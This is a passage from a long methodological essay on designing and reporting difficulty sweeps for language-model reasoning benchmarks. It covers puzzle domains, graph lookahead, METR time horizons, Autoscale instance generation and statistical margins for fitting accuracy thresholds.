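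Failure points are also hard to compare when tasks have different chance scores. Guessing gives about 50% on PetriBench's yes-or-no tasks and almost 0% on its two counting tasks. A threshold of 50% accuracy is therefore about halfway between guessing and a perfect score on the counting tasks, but it is chance level on the yes-or-no tasks, where the halfway point is about 75%.

Comparing two models on the same instances in one domain gives a meaningful ranking for that domain, whatever the difficulty levels are called. One can then count the domains in which each model leads without assuming that an eight-disk puzzle and a 9 × 9 grid are equally hard.

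Another option is to choose sizes by one reference model's accuracy, as Choi and colleagues did. Suppose the reference model scores 50% at the chosen size in both Blocksworld and Sudoku. If a tested model scores 80% in Blocksworld and 40% in Sudoku, it is stronger in Blocksworld relative to the reference model. This doesn't show that Blocksworld is easier in general. A reference model that was unusually good at Blocksworld would score 50% at a larger size there, and the tested model's apparent strength might shrink or disappear.

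### The cost of covering many domains

For a given total number of puzzles, a benchmark with more domains has fewer puzzles in each. Suppose 300 puzzles are split evenly among D domains, and accuracy averages around 50% but varies between domains with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of a single domain's score is about 50 / √(300/D) points. The standard error of the estimated average accuracy across all domains of the same general kind, including untested ones, is about √(25²/D + 50²/300) points.

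| Design | Standard error for one domain | Standard error for the wider average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 domains with 60 puzzles each | 6.5 points | 11.5 points |
| 20 domains with 15 puzzles each | 12.9 points | 6.3 points |

With a fixed number of instances, covering more domains gives a better estimate of general performance but leaves fewer instances for measuring each domain. A difficulty curve needs several sizes per domain, which divides the instances further. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* has only five puzzles for each combination of kind and length, so solving one more raises the score for that combination by 20 percentage points.

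Even the scores for whole kinds of puzzle are imprecise. GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 Sudoku puzzles, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Technical failures add to the uncertainty, since 35% of GPT-5.2's requests ended before it returned anything when it had to solve puzzles in a single answer at its highest reasoning setting.

The estimate for the wider average also assumes that the designer picked the domains at random and that they are independent. Waugh instead chose the 20 most common kinds of puzzle with verified solutions. They all use grids, and the models had to read each grid as text and give their moves as coordinates. A weakness in reading coordinates could therefore lower all 20 scores at once. If the domains' departures from the wider average have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, 20 domains provide about as much information as two independent ones, because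 the effective number is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9.

Format can affect several domains in the other benchmarks too. When Koussios and colleagues rewrote the same Petri nets in a more explicit notation, four models' average accuracy rose by up to about 6 points. In NPPC, most of QwQ-32B's errors on 3-SAT were badly formatted answers, mainly because the model reached its length limit before it finished reasoning. The same limit could lower its scores on NPPC's other 11 problems, and the results would look like 12 separate failures of reasoning.

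All five benchmarks also give the model complete rules and a problem with an exactly checkable answer, so even a long list of such puzzles can leave out tasks with missing information or unclear goals. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which training on NP-complete problems improved models' reasoning more generally, so skill at these puzzles can carry over to other tasks. But it doesn't always carry over, even between groups of puzzles. In *BeyondBench*, the version of Qwen2.5-72B with extra mathematical training scored higher than the ordinary version on the number sequences (55% against 46%) but lower on the hard group (13% against 33%).

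## Do real tasks reach the sizes at which models fail?

A benchmark designer can keep adding disks or blocks to a puzzle until every model fails, but people may never need to solve problems that large. A model's failure at 200 parcels doesn't matter to a delivery company that never has more than 20 to route. Judging this objection to difficulty sweeps requires knowing the sizes at which models fail and the sizes of real tasks. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, measured both for problems about graphs and proofs.

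### How far ahead a solver has to look

In the graph problems, the prompt lists one-way links between numbered points, and the model has to find a path from a start to a goal. The study's main measure of complexity is *lookahead*, the number of steps a solver must search outward from the start before it knows which first move is right. Suppose the links are 5 → 4, 4 → 1, 5 → 3 and 3 → 6, and the model has to get from 5 to 6. After one step, the solver has reached 4 and 3 and can't tell which is better. After two steps, it has reached 1 and 6 and knows to go to 3 first, so the lookahead is 2. The study also counts *branches*, the links that leave the start, of which there are two here.

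Lookahead can be much smaller than the distance to the goal. If the start has only one outgoing link, the first move is obvious and the lookahead is 1, even if the goal is 500 steps away. If it has two branches and the wrong one ends after three points, the lookahead is 4, because searching four steps rules out that branch and leaves only one option.

By this measure, an existing benchmark called NLGraph covers very little of the range. NLGraph sorts its graphs into easy, medium and hard by their number of points. The hard graphs have at least 26 points, and each possible link is present with a probability of at least 0.3. For random graphs with N points and link probability p, the average path length is about

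(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 0.5

This gives an upper limit of 1.8 steps on the average lookahead for 26 points. Adding points at the same density doesn't raise the limit, which is 1.7 steps for 100 points. The "hard" graphs are therefore larger but don't require a deeper search. OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path in 99% of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 96%, so these scores show a ceiling effect.

### Where the models collapsed

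Rameshkumar and colleagues wrote a generator that sets lookahead and branches directly. It builds one path from the start to the goal and adds wrong branches of about the same length, so that a solver can't rule them out early. It then attaches extra points, undoing any that would lower the lookahead. It shuffles the point numbers and rejects a graph unless exactly one path leads to the goal, so every instance has a solution.

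The resulting Deep Reasoning Dataset has 2,220 problems. Lookahead runs from 2 to 800, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches and ten graphs for each combination. The dataset also includes simple chains of up to 1,536 steps. Each graph also has an English version, in which each point is a made-up word and each link is a sentence such as "If someone is movo, then they are retil". The model has to give the next step in a proof that a person has some property.

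The study tested August 2024 to May 2025 versions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. On the graph problems, accuracy dropped abruptly, mostly at a lookahead of about 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. The reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the other two. The full o3 model, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512 because of its cost, found 10% of the paths when there were two branches and none when there were more.

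On the proof problems, the reasoning models' accuracy fell sharply at a lookahead of about 16 to 32. It then stayed near 50% with two branches and 25% with four, which is what guessing would give.

The reasoning models rarely reached their output limit, so lack of space was not the main cause of their failures. Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is limited. But a larger lookahead also makes the prompt longer. A graph with a lookahead of 200 and 16 branches has more than 3,200 points, so the model has to find the right links among thousands. In 15 of the 20 failed attempts that the researchers read, R1 had overlooked a link in the prompt. All the models also failed on long chains, which need no search, yet they were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in order. Much of the difficulty may therefore lie in finding items in a long, disordered list.

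### How complex real graphs and proofs are

The researchers then calculated the lookahead between pairs of points in large real graphs, including knowledge graphs, citation networks and maps of biomedical interactions. They also counted the lines of mathematical proofs in the NaturalProofs collection, as a rough equivalent of lookahead. The table compares these distributions with the models' collapse points.

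| Collection | Approximate collapse point | Where it falls in the collection | Share at least that complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knowledge graph from Wikidata | Lookahead of 100 | 99th percentile | About 1% |
| 24 other graph datasets, combined | Lookahead of 100 | 99th percentile | About 1% |
| NaturalProofs | 16 to 32 lines | 50th to 75th percentile | 25% to 50% |

The paper concludes that most real cases fall in the range where the models succeed and that a long tail falls outside that range. This describes the graphs well, but for proofs the "tail" is a quarter to a half of the collection, so the models would fail on a large share of ordinary cases.

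The number of branches has a long tail too. In every graph collection, three-quarters of the points have no more than about seven outgoing links, but some have thousands. Because the paper gives separate distributions for lookahead and branches, we can't tell how often a real case combines a deep search with many branches.

These percentages give every pair of points in a collection equal weight, so they don't measure how often people ask such questions. Users probably ask more often about closely related things. One of the paper's examples, a question about the asteroids between two others, takes 177 steps in a knowledge graph. Few people will ever ask it, and an ordinary search program can answer it.

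The comparison for proofs is even weaker, because a line of a mathematical proof is very different from a sentence about made-up words. In a more direct test, researchers changed one line in each of a sample of real proofs, for instance by replacing "=" with "≠", and asked the models to find the error. Accuracy fell sharply as the proofs got longer, but it also fell for unchanged proofs, where the right answer was "no error", partly because the collection is noisy.

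The collapse points are also out of date for current models. The distribution of real task sizes stays useful for longer, because researchers can combine it with a newer model's difficulty curve.

### Combining a difficulty curve with real sizes

If A(s) is a model's accuracy on tasks of size s and w(s) is the share of real tasks with that size, then its expected accuracy in use is

Σ A(s) × w(s)

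where the sum covers all sizes. If a model solved everything below its collapse point and nothing above it, this would equal the share of tasks below that point. For the collections above, that would be about 99% for graphs and 50% to 75% for proofs.

Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 planning tasks a year, and only 1% of them are large. The accuracies and costs in this table are invented.

| Size | Tasks | Accuracy | Failures | Cost per failure | Total cost |
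|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | 98% | 18 | $10 | $180 |
| Medium | 90 | 90% | 9 | $50 | $450 |
| Large | 10 | 10% | 9 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 96.4% | 36 | | $45,630 |

On a benchmark with only small tasks, the model would score 98%, less than two points above its true average. The objection to sweeps is right that a test at the usual size can predict average accuracy well, even for a model that nearly always fails on large tasks.

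The large tasks cause a quarter of the failures and almost 99% of the cost. They would cause more than half of the cost if a large failure cost over three times as much as any other. The expected cost per task is the sum over sizes of w(s) × (1 − A(s)) × c(s), where w(s) is the share of tasks of size s, 1 − A(s) is their failure rate, and c(s) is the cost of a failure. A size with a small share of tasks can therefore still matter if its failure rate and cost per failure are both high.

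This can also change which model a company should choose. Raising accuracy on small tasks from 98% to 99% would prevent nine failures and save $90, while raising it on large tasks from 10% to 50% would prevent only four failures but save $20,000. The first improvement gives the higher average accuracy (97.3% against 96.8%), so a company that compared averages would choose the model that saves less money.

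A random sample of 100 real tasks would have a 37% chance of including no large ones, so testing the model on such a sample isn't enough. The company needs its records to estimate how common large tasks are, and a sweep that deliberately includes large tasks to estimate how often the model fails on them.

Failures on large tasks do not always cause harm, however. A program can check a route or a block-stacking plan before anyone uses it, and a company that can recognize a large task in advance can give it to a person or a classical planner. The company can easily count parcels or blocks, but it would have to search the graph to measure lookahead.

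The mix of task sizes can also change because models improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that coding agents at the company were handling increasingly complex tasks. A test that matched last year's tasks may therefore be too easy to represent this year's.

### Human time as a scale of difficulty

The weighted sum requires a measure of size that applies to all the tasks. Disks, blocks and lookahead each measure size in one domain, but office work has no such unit. METR measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them, which puts debugging a program and training a classifier on the same scale.

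METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt each task with the same instructions as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs each agent on the tasks, usually six times per task, and a program scores the results. Finally, it fits this curve separately for each agent:

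ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, p is the agent's chance of success, and α and β are the two numbers to estimate. The left side is the log-odds of success, which fall by β each time the human time doubles. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the log-odds are zero, or 2^(α/β). With β = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of two hours, the curve gives a 77% chance of success on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks.

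Tasks of similar length can still differ in difficulty, as puzzles of one size do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 50% horizon is also a poor guide where failures have serious consequences. With β = 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about 1/200 as long as the 50% horizon. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and one broken task could distort the result.

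The main advantage of measuring tasks by how long they take people, rather than by puzzle size, is the link to real work. Employers often know roughly how long their tasks take, so they can estimate w(t), the share of tasks at each length t, and combine it with an agent's success rate at each length.

Real tasks allow less experimental control than puzzles. A generator can add a disk to Tower of Hanoi and leave everything else unchanged, but making a programming task an hour longer also changes what it involves. Human time can also overstate the difficulty of mechanical work. At one move per second, a person would need 12 days without a break to solve the 20-disk Hanoi puzzle, yet each move follows from a simple rule, and GPT-4.1-mini completed all of them in the MAKER system.

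Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI. They reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and replaced the straight line in log₂(human time) with a flexible curve, which predicted results better on tasks it hadn't been fitted to. Difficulty rose with human time overall but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

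They also note that 29% of the human times are expert estimates, because METR lacked valid measurements. Human time is strongly linked to AI success across METR's software tasks as a whole, but other studies they cite found weak links for video understanding and for a broad range of job tasks. In those areas, human time may measure difficulty no better than the number of points in a graph does.

### Horizons and real work in late 2026

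METR's horizon estimates stayed imprecise after Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains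 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Success on everyday work is much lower than these horizons suggest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6, METR's formula predicts about 90% success on a three-hour task. The comparison is rough because the models and the value of β may differ. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

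In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that benchmark-based estimates of the time horizon at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because his benchmark figures are extrapolated from Epoch AI's capability index. He also discusses the possibility that some of the companies' real tasks were impossible, which could explain some of the gap.

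The two sets of human times also differ because METR's testers come to a task with little background and may need far longer than an employee who knows the project. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours could be much longer on METR's scale. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most work and are scored automatically. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result.

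Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found similar evidence by testing six models on Epoch AI's own staff work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Current models therefore still fail at office tasks of the lengths people meet every day, whereas even the 2025 models would have failed on only about 1% of the graph cases.

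## How should a difficulty sweep be designed and reported?

A difficulty sweep costs more than a test at one size and leaves more room for mistakes, such as the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in Apple's study. A researcher can avoid most of these mistakes by working in this order:

1. State the claim to be tested.
2. Choose the setting to vary, and list everything that changes with it.
3. Generate instances and prove that each one has a solution.
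4. Run a small pilot to find the floor and the ceiling.
5. Place most of the sizes between them.
6. Run the main test on new instances.
7. Fit a curve.
8. Report the results at every size.

### The claim and the setting

The sizes to test depend on what the researcher wants to show. To show that a model's threshold size in Blocksworld is above 30 blocks, they need to test sizes on both sides of 30. They need many 20-block tasks, and hardly any others, to show that the model solves 95% of tasks of that size. The claim should also specify the conditions, such as whether the model may run code and whether any valid plan counts as correct.

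Adding blocks lengthens the prompt and usually the plan, so a fall in accuracy could come from either. A second series of tasks can help separate the two effects, for example one with 10 to 50 blocks in which the shortest plan is always 12 actions. If accuracy falls in that series too, longer plans can't be the whole explanation.

Tasks with the same number of objects can be very different. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) show that a task in Childsnack, a domain about serving sandwiches to children, has 3c + t + s + 3 objects, where c is the number of children, t the number of trays and s the number of sandwiches, which must be at least c. A 20-object task could have four children, one tray and four sandwiches, or one child, 13 trays and one sandwich. Gros and colleagues choose at random among all the allowed combinations, which avoids favoring one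 kind of task but makes tasks of the same size vary a lot.

### Instances that are sure to have a solution

The safest way to get a solvable instance is to build it from a solution. In Countdown, the generator can combine the input numbers and use the result as the target. In a sliding or stacking puzzle, it can start at the goal and make random legal moves in reverse. This works at any size, though the number of random moves is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest plan.

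Otherwise a solver has to check each instance. If the solver runs out of time, it remains unknown whether the instance has a solution, and discarding all such instances leaves a set that is too easy at the largest sizes. Checking can also be slow. Gros and colleagues left Sokoban out of their study because its generator stops with an error whenever it produces an unsolvable instance, so they would have had to restart it repeatedly.

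The checking program can also have errors. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) generates problems about arguments whose conclusions can change when new information arrives. Its generator rejects any candidate that fails its checks, and a program called an argumentation engine computes the results used to score answers. The researchers compared this engine with a separately written one on 11,400 cases, and all statuses and query answers matched.

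### How Autoscale searches for a smooth rise in difficulty

Planning researchers usually test their programs on tasks from past International Planning Competitions. Torralba, Seipp and Sievers report in *Automatic Configuration of Benchmark Sets for Classical Planning* that this collection contains duplicate tasks, unsolvable tasks and domains with modeling errors. They consider its most important fault to be the very small range of difficulty in many domains. Modern planners solve every task in some domains, while other domains have tasks that are much too hard for planners that must find an optimal plan.

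Large jumps in difficulty between tasks can also hide real differences between planners. Suppose planner B is always twice as fast as planner A, each task takes three times as long as the one before, and the time limit is 300 seconds. If A solves a task in 250 seconds, the next one would take A 750 seconds and B 375, so both fail it and their coverage is the same. If times only doubled from task to task, the next one would take A 500 seconds and B 250, so B would solve one more task than A.

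The same researchers built a tool called Autoscale to fix this. Torralba, Seipp and Sievers, in *Automatic Instance Generation for Classical Planning* (2021), describe how it works:

1. The designer lists the generator's settings and their allowed ranges. In Nomystery, where a truck with limited fuel delivers packages, the settings include the numbers of locations and packages and the amount of spare fuel.
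2. Autoscale proposes sequences of 30 settings in which the numbers of objects grow steadily, such as 5 locations and 9 packages, then 6 and 10, 7 and 11, and 8 and 13. Spare fuel stays constant within a sequence, because more fuel can make a task easier.
3. It generates three tasks per setting and runs a group of strong planners for up to three minutes on each, keeping only the fastest time. It also runs a simple baseline planner.
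4. It gives each sequence a penalty, which is lowest if times grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 from one setting to the next. An optimization program uses the penalties to choose which sequences to try next.
5. It joins parts of the best sequences into a set of 30 settings. The set must include some tasks that the baseline planner solves quickly and some that should take the best planners far longer than the usual half-hour limit.
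6. It generates the final tasks with new random seeds, so that the set doesn't consist of individual tasks that happened to suit the planners used in the search.

Torralba and colleagues ran the search with planners available by 2014 and tested the resulting tasks with eight planners from 2018. The eight planners form 28 pairs, which gives 728 comparisons across 26 domains. When the planners had to find any plan quickly, the number of comparisons in which the two planners solved different numbers of tasks doubled, from 294 on the competition tasks to 588 on the new ones. In Blocksworld, each of the eight planners solved all 35 competition tasks but only between 6 and 21 of the 30 new ones.

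The gain was much smaller for planners that must find an optimal plan. The number of pairs with different coverage rose from 567 to 598, with increases in 12 domains and decreases in 9. A pair counts if its coverage differs by even one task, so these totals don't show how reliable the differences are.

Planner running times may be the wrong measure of difficulty for language models, since Verma found that solver effort didn't reliably predict models' answers. A designer could keep Autoscale's search but replace running times with a model's accuracy, which Choi and colleagues used to tune their puzzle levels.

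### The pilot and the choice of sizes

A pilot might use ten instances at each of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 blocks. Its results are very rough, since a model that solves none of ten instances could still have a true success rate of about 28%, but they are enough to show which part of the range needs more attention.

Another way to find the threshold is a staircase, a method from research on human perception. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) describes the simple version, in which the task gets harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. The difficulty settles around the 50% point, in fewer trials than testing at fixed levels would take. However, a staircase gives little information about the slope, and it can miss a reversal like the one in Countdown, where puzzles get harder and then easier as their size increases.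 Including a few widely spaced sizes protects against missing a reversal.

The main test should concentrate on sizes where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) recommends success rates between about 15% and 85%. If the success-rate curve is logistic, the most precise design puts half the trials where the success rate is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%.

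But finding those two points requires knowing the curve in advance. If the true slope is four times as steep as expected, the design needs about 17 times as many trials as the best design (an efficiency of 5.7%). A researcher can reduce this risk by using more sizes, or by running a small batch, refitting the curve and then choosing the next sizes.

### How to divide 500 instances

The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on N instances is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). At 50% accuracy, 500 instances of one size give a margin of ±4.4 percentage points. Dividing them among five sizes leaves 100 at each, with a margin of ±9.8 points. Each score is less precise, but the researcher can fit a curve of accuracy against size.

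The table shows what 500 instances would reveal about model B, the invented model whose accuracy follows a logistic curve and reaches 50% at 12 steps.

| Instances | Largest margin for accuracy at a tested size | Margin for the threshold size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at 12 steps | ±4.4 points | No estimate |
| 250 each at 10 and 14 | ±4.8 points | ±0.30 steps |
| 100 each at 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 | ±9.8 points | ±0.33 steps |
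| 100 each at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 | ±9.8 points | ±0.45 steps |
| 100 each at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | ±7.6 points | ±1.3 steps |

Two well-chosen sizes give the most precise estimate of the threshold, but they can't show whether a logistic curve is the right shape, because one can pass through any two points with success rates between 0% and 100%. Five sizes between 8 and 16 allow that check and give an estimate that is almost as precise. If the logistic shape is right, the curve fitted to all five sizes also gives the accuracy at 12 steps to within 6.1 points, compared with 9.8 points from the 100 instances of that size alone.

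Adding new instances usually reduces the standard error more than repeating answers to the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. In his example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. By his formula, one answer to each of 100 questions gives a standard error of 5 points, five answers to each of 20 questions give 7.6, and 100 answers to one question give 29. Standard Tower of Hanoi has only one instance for each number of disks, so repeating answers is the only option there.

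These margins also require the instances to be independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school math problems made from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each of 100 problems came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the 100 problems were ten versions each of ten templates. Building a hundred Sokoban puzzles on ten maps could increase the standard deviation in the same way. A pilot can also help estimate this increase. Qiu used results from 15 other questions to predict a 3.49-fold increase and measured a 3.52-fold one.

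### Testing until the result is precise enough

Gros and colleagues test learned policies, which are rules for choosing the next action in any task from a domain. At each size, their program runs the policy on new random tasks until the 90% confidence interval for its coverage extends no more than 5 percentage points either way, so the number of instances isn't fixed in advance. The program then moves to the next size, and stops when coverage has been below 30% at two sizes in a row.

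This puts the most tasks at the sizes that need them. By the usual formula, a size with 50% coverage needs about 270 tasks, while one with 95% coverage needs about 50. The rule should also set a minimum number of runs, because the usual confidence interval has zero width if the first few runs all succeed.

On competition tasks, a Blocksworld policy's coverage was mostly 0% or 100% at each size, with large gaps between the sizes. With the new method, its coverage clearly declined as the number of blocks grew. Reporting only the largest size reached would have hidden much of the difference between two other Blocksworld policies. They reached similar sizes, 56 and 59 blocks, but their coverage summed over all sizes was 45.4 and 52.3.

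The statistical guarantee applies to each size separately, so in a sweep over 20 sizes, about two estimates could be wrong by more than 5 points. It also covers only average performance on the tasks the generator tends to produce, so a policy with a good average may still fail on a rare but important kind of task.

Müller, Rudolph and colleagues extend the method to such cases in *Toward a General Framework for Evaluating Per-Domain Generalization* (2026). The researcher specifies in formal logic which tasks to generate, for example those in which all blocks start on the table and end in one tower. A language model rewrites the existing generator to produce only those tasks, and a theorem prover checks the output and returns any violations for correction. This took between 6 and 21 minutes in the three domains they tried.

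They then tested a neural network, a Python program written by a language model, and the planner LAMA on sizes from 10 to 100, with 150 runs at each size. In Satellite, a domain about taking pictures from space, the special tasks began with an instrument already switched on. The neural network and LAMA solved nearly all of them, but the Python program solved only 40% to 80%, because it could fail in that case.

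In Transport, the special tasks had one package to deliver, at most two roads away, however many trucks and places there were. All three methods solved every task at every size, so extra objects alone did not make the tasks harder for them.

The extension itself needs careful checking. In Satellite, the rewritten generator added unrequested satellites, which made the tasks easier than intended. The study also allowed at most 120 actions per task. Building one tower from blocks on the table takes two actions for every block except the bottom one, so no solver could finish a tower of more than 61 blocks. Gros and colleagues avoided part of this problem by raising their limit as the tasks grew.

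### Fitting the curve and finding the threshold

The standard logistic fit assumes that accuracy p at size n follows

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × n

where b is the slope. If the model solves k of the N instances at a given size, the best values of a and b are those that maximize the sum, over all sizes, of

k × ln(p) + (N − k) × ln(1 − p)

The threshold is the size at which p is 50%. The left side of the first equation is then zero, so the threshold is a / b.

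Suppose model B is tested on 100 instances of each size and solves 95 at 8 steps, 82 at 10, 50 at 12, 18 at 14 and 5 at 16. The fit gives a = 8.95 and b = 0.746, so the threshold is 12.0 steps. The fitted accuracy is 80% at (a − ln 4) / b, or 10.1 steps.

The uncertainty in the threshold depends on the uncertainty in both numbers:

Var(a / b) ≈ [Var(a) − 2(a / b) × Cov(a, b) + (a / b)² × Var(b)] / b²

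Statistical software reports these variances and the covariance with the fit. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the result, or 11.7 to 12.3 steps in this case.

Bootstrapping is an alternative that doesn't need this formula. A program resamples the instances at each size with replacement, refits the curve, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting thresholds form the interval. If some instances are related, the program should resample whole groups first. METR, for example, resamples families of similar tasks, then tasks, then attempts.

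A fitted threshold can be inconsistent with the raw results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes, yet succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. It failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. With only 14 tasks between one and four hours, neither the horizon nor the 60% success rate is precise, but a reader who saw only the horizon wouldn't know that the two conflict.

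### Why extrapolation is unsafe

Different curves can nearly match at every tested size and then diverge at larger sizes. Model A, the other invented model, has a 2% risk of a fatal error at each step. Suppose a researcher tests it only on instances of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, where its accuracy falls from 96% to 82%. A logistic curve fits these five values to within 1.3 points, a difference far too small to detect with 100 instances per size. The fitted curve's threshold is about 17.5 steps, but Model A's true threshold is 34 steps, and it still succeeds 70% of the time at 17.5 steps.

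A confidence interval doesn't protect against this, because it is calculated from an assumed curve shape. The only remedy is to test sizes on both sides of the threshold. If a model still scores 90% on the largest instances, the report should say only that the threshold is above that size.

Results on the easiest tasks can also shift the estimate. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours when it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. As an experiment, it changed all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve can reach 50% at a longer task length.

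METR also fitted several other reasonable curves to the original data. Across these curves, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The same comparison is a sensible check on any threshold near the edge of a sweep's tested range.

### What to report

The table lists what readers need to interpret a sweep, with invented entries for a test in Blocksworld.

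| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Threshold above 30 blocks, counting any valid plan |
| Sizes, instances and repeats | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 blocks; 100 new random instances each; one answer per instance |
| Correct answers at each size | 97, 84, 61, 30 and 8 |
| Output limit | 64,000 tokens |
| Answers cut off by the limit | 0, 0, 2, 9 and 31, all counted as failures |
| Solvability | Every instance built by legal moves from its goal |
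| Solver baseline | LAMA with 30 minutes per instance; 100, 100, 98, 95 and 90 solved |
| Tools | None; the model could not run code |
| Model | Exact version, reasoning setting and date |

The lowest scores may partly reflect answers that the limit cut off. In this example, 31 of the 92 failures at 50 blocks were unfinished answers, so a higher limit might have raised the score. The solver baseline shows how hard the same instances are for a program built for planning. Tool access matters because a model that can run code may write a planner, in which case the test measures something different.

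A model's reasoning setting can change its score as much as a large difference in instance size. In *ArgGYM*, by Deveci and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B solved 6.2% of the problems at its low setting and 21.2% at its high setting. The paper describes its 15 levels as increasing in structure, without claiming that difficulty rises evenly from one to the next, which is good practice for any sweep with uncalibrated levels.

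Scores near 0% or 100% need a different formula for the margin of error, because the usual one gives a margin of zero when a model solves every instance or none. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 0 correct answers out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals from the usual formula contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

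### Cost and a moving range

Stopping a sweep after two very low scores avoids running the instances that need the most compute, but it would have missed the easier large instances in Countdown. To guard against this, a sweep can also include a few instances at one much larger size, which adds little compute.

Checking the results takes time too. METR makes about 1,000 runs to evaluate a model. This should take about a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to restart failed runs, repair tasks, look for cheating and check whether the model had enough tokens.

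A difficulty range that suits today's models will soon be too easy. In January, METR (2026) increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. By February, METR (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

Extending a puzzle sweep is much easier, because a generator can produce larger instances immediately. Researchers should keep some of the old sizes when they add new ones, so that they can compare new and old models at the same sizes.

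### When to use one size instead

For a claim about a single size, a one-size test can detect much smaller differences than a sweep with the same number of instances. In an example by Miller, detecting a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 969 questions. By the same formula, a test with 500 questions can detect a 4.2-point difference, and a test with 100 can detect a 9.3-point difference.

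These figures assume that both models answer the same questions and that repeated answers have removed the random variation within each question. Using the same questions reduces the variance of the difference between the models' scores, by a third in Miller's example, because models tend to find the same questions hard. A sweep that compares two models should therefore give both of them the same instances at every size.
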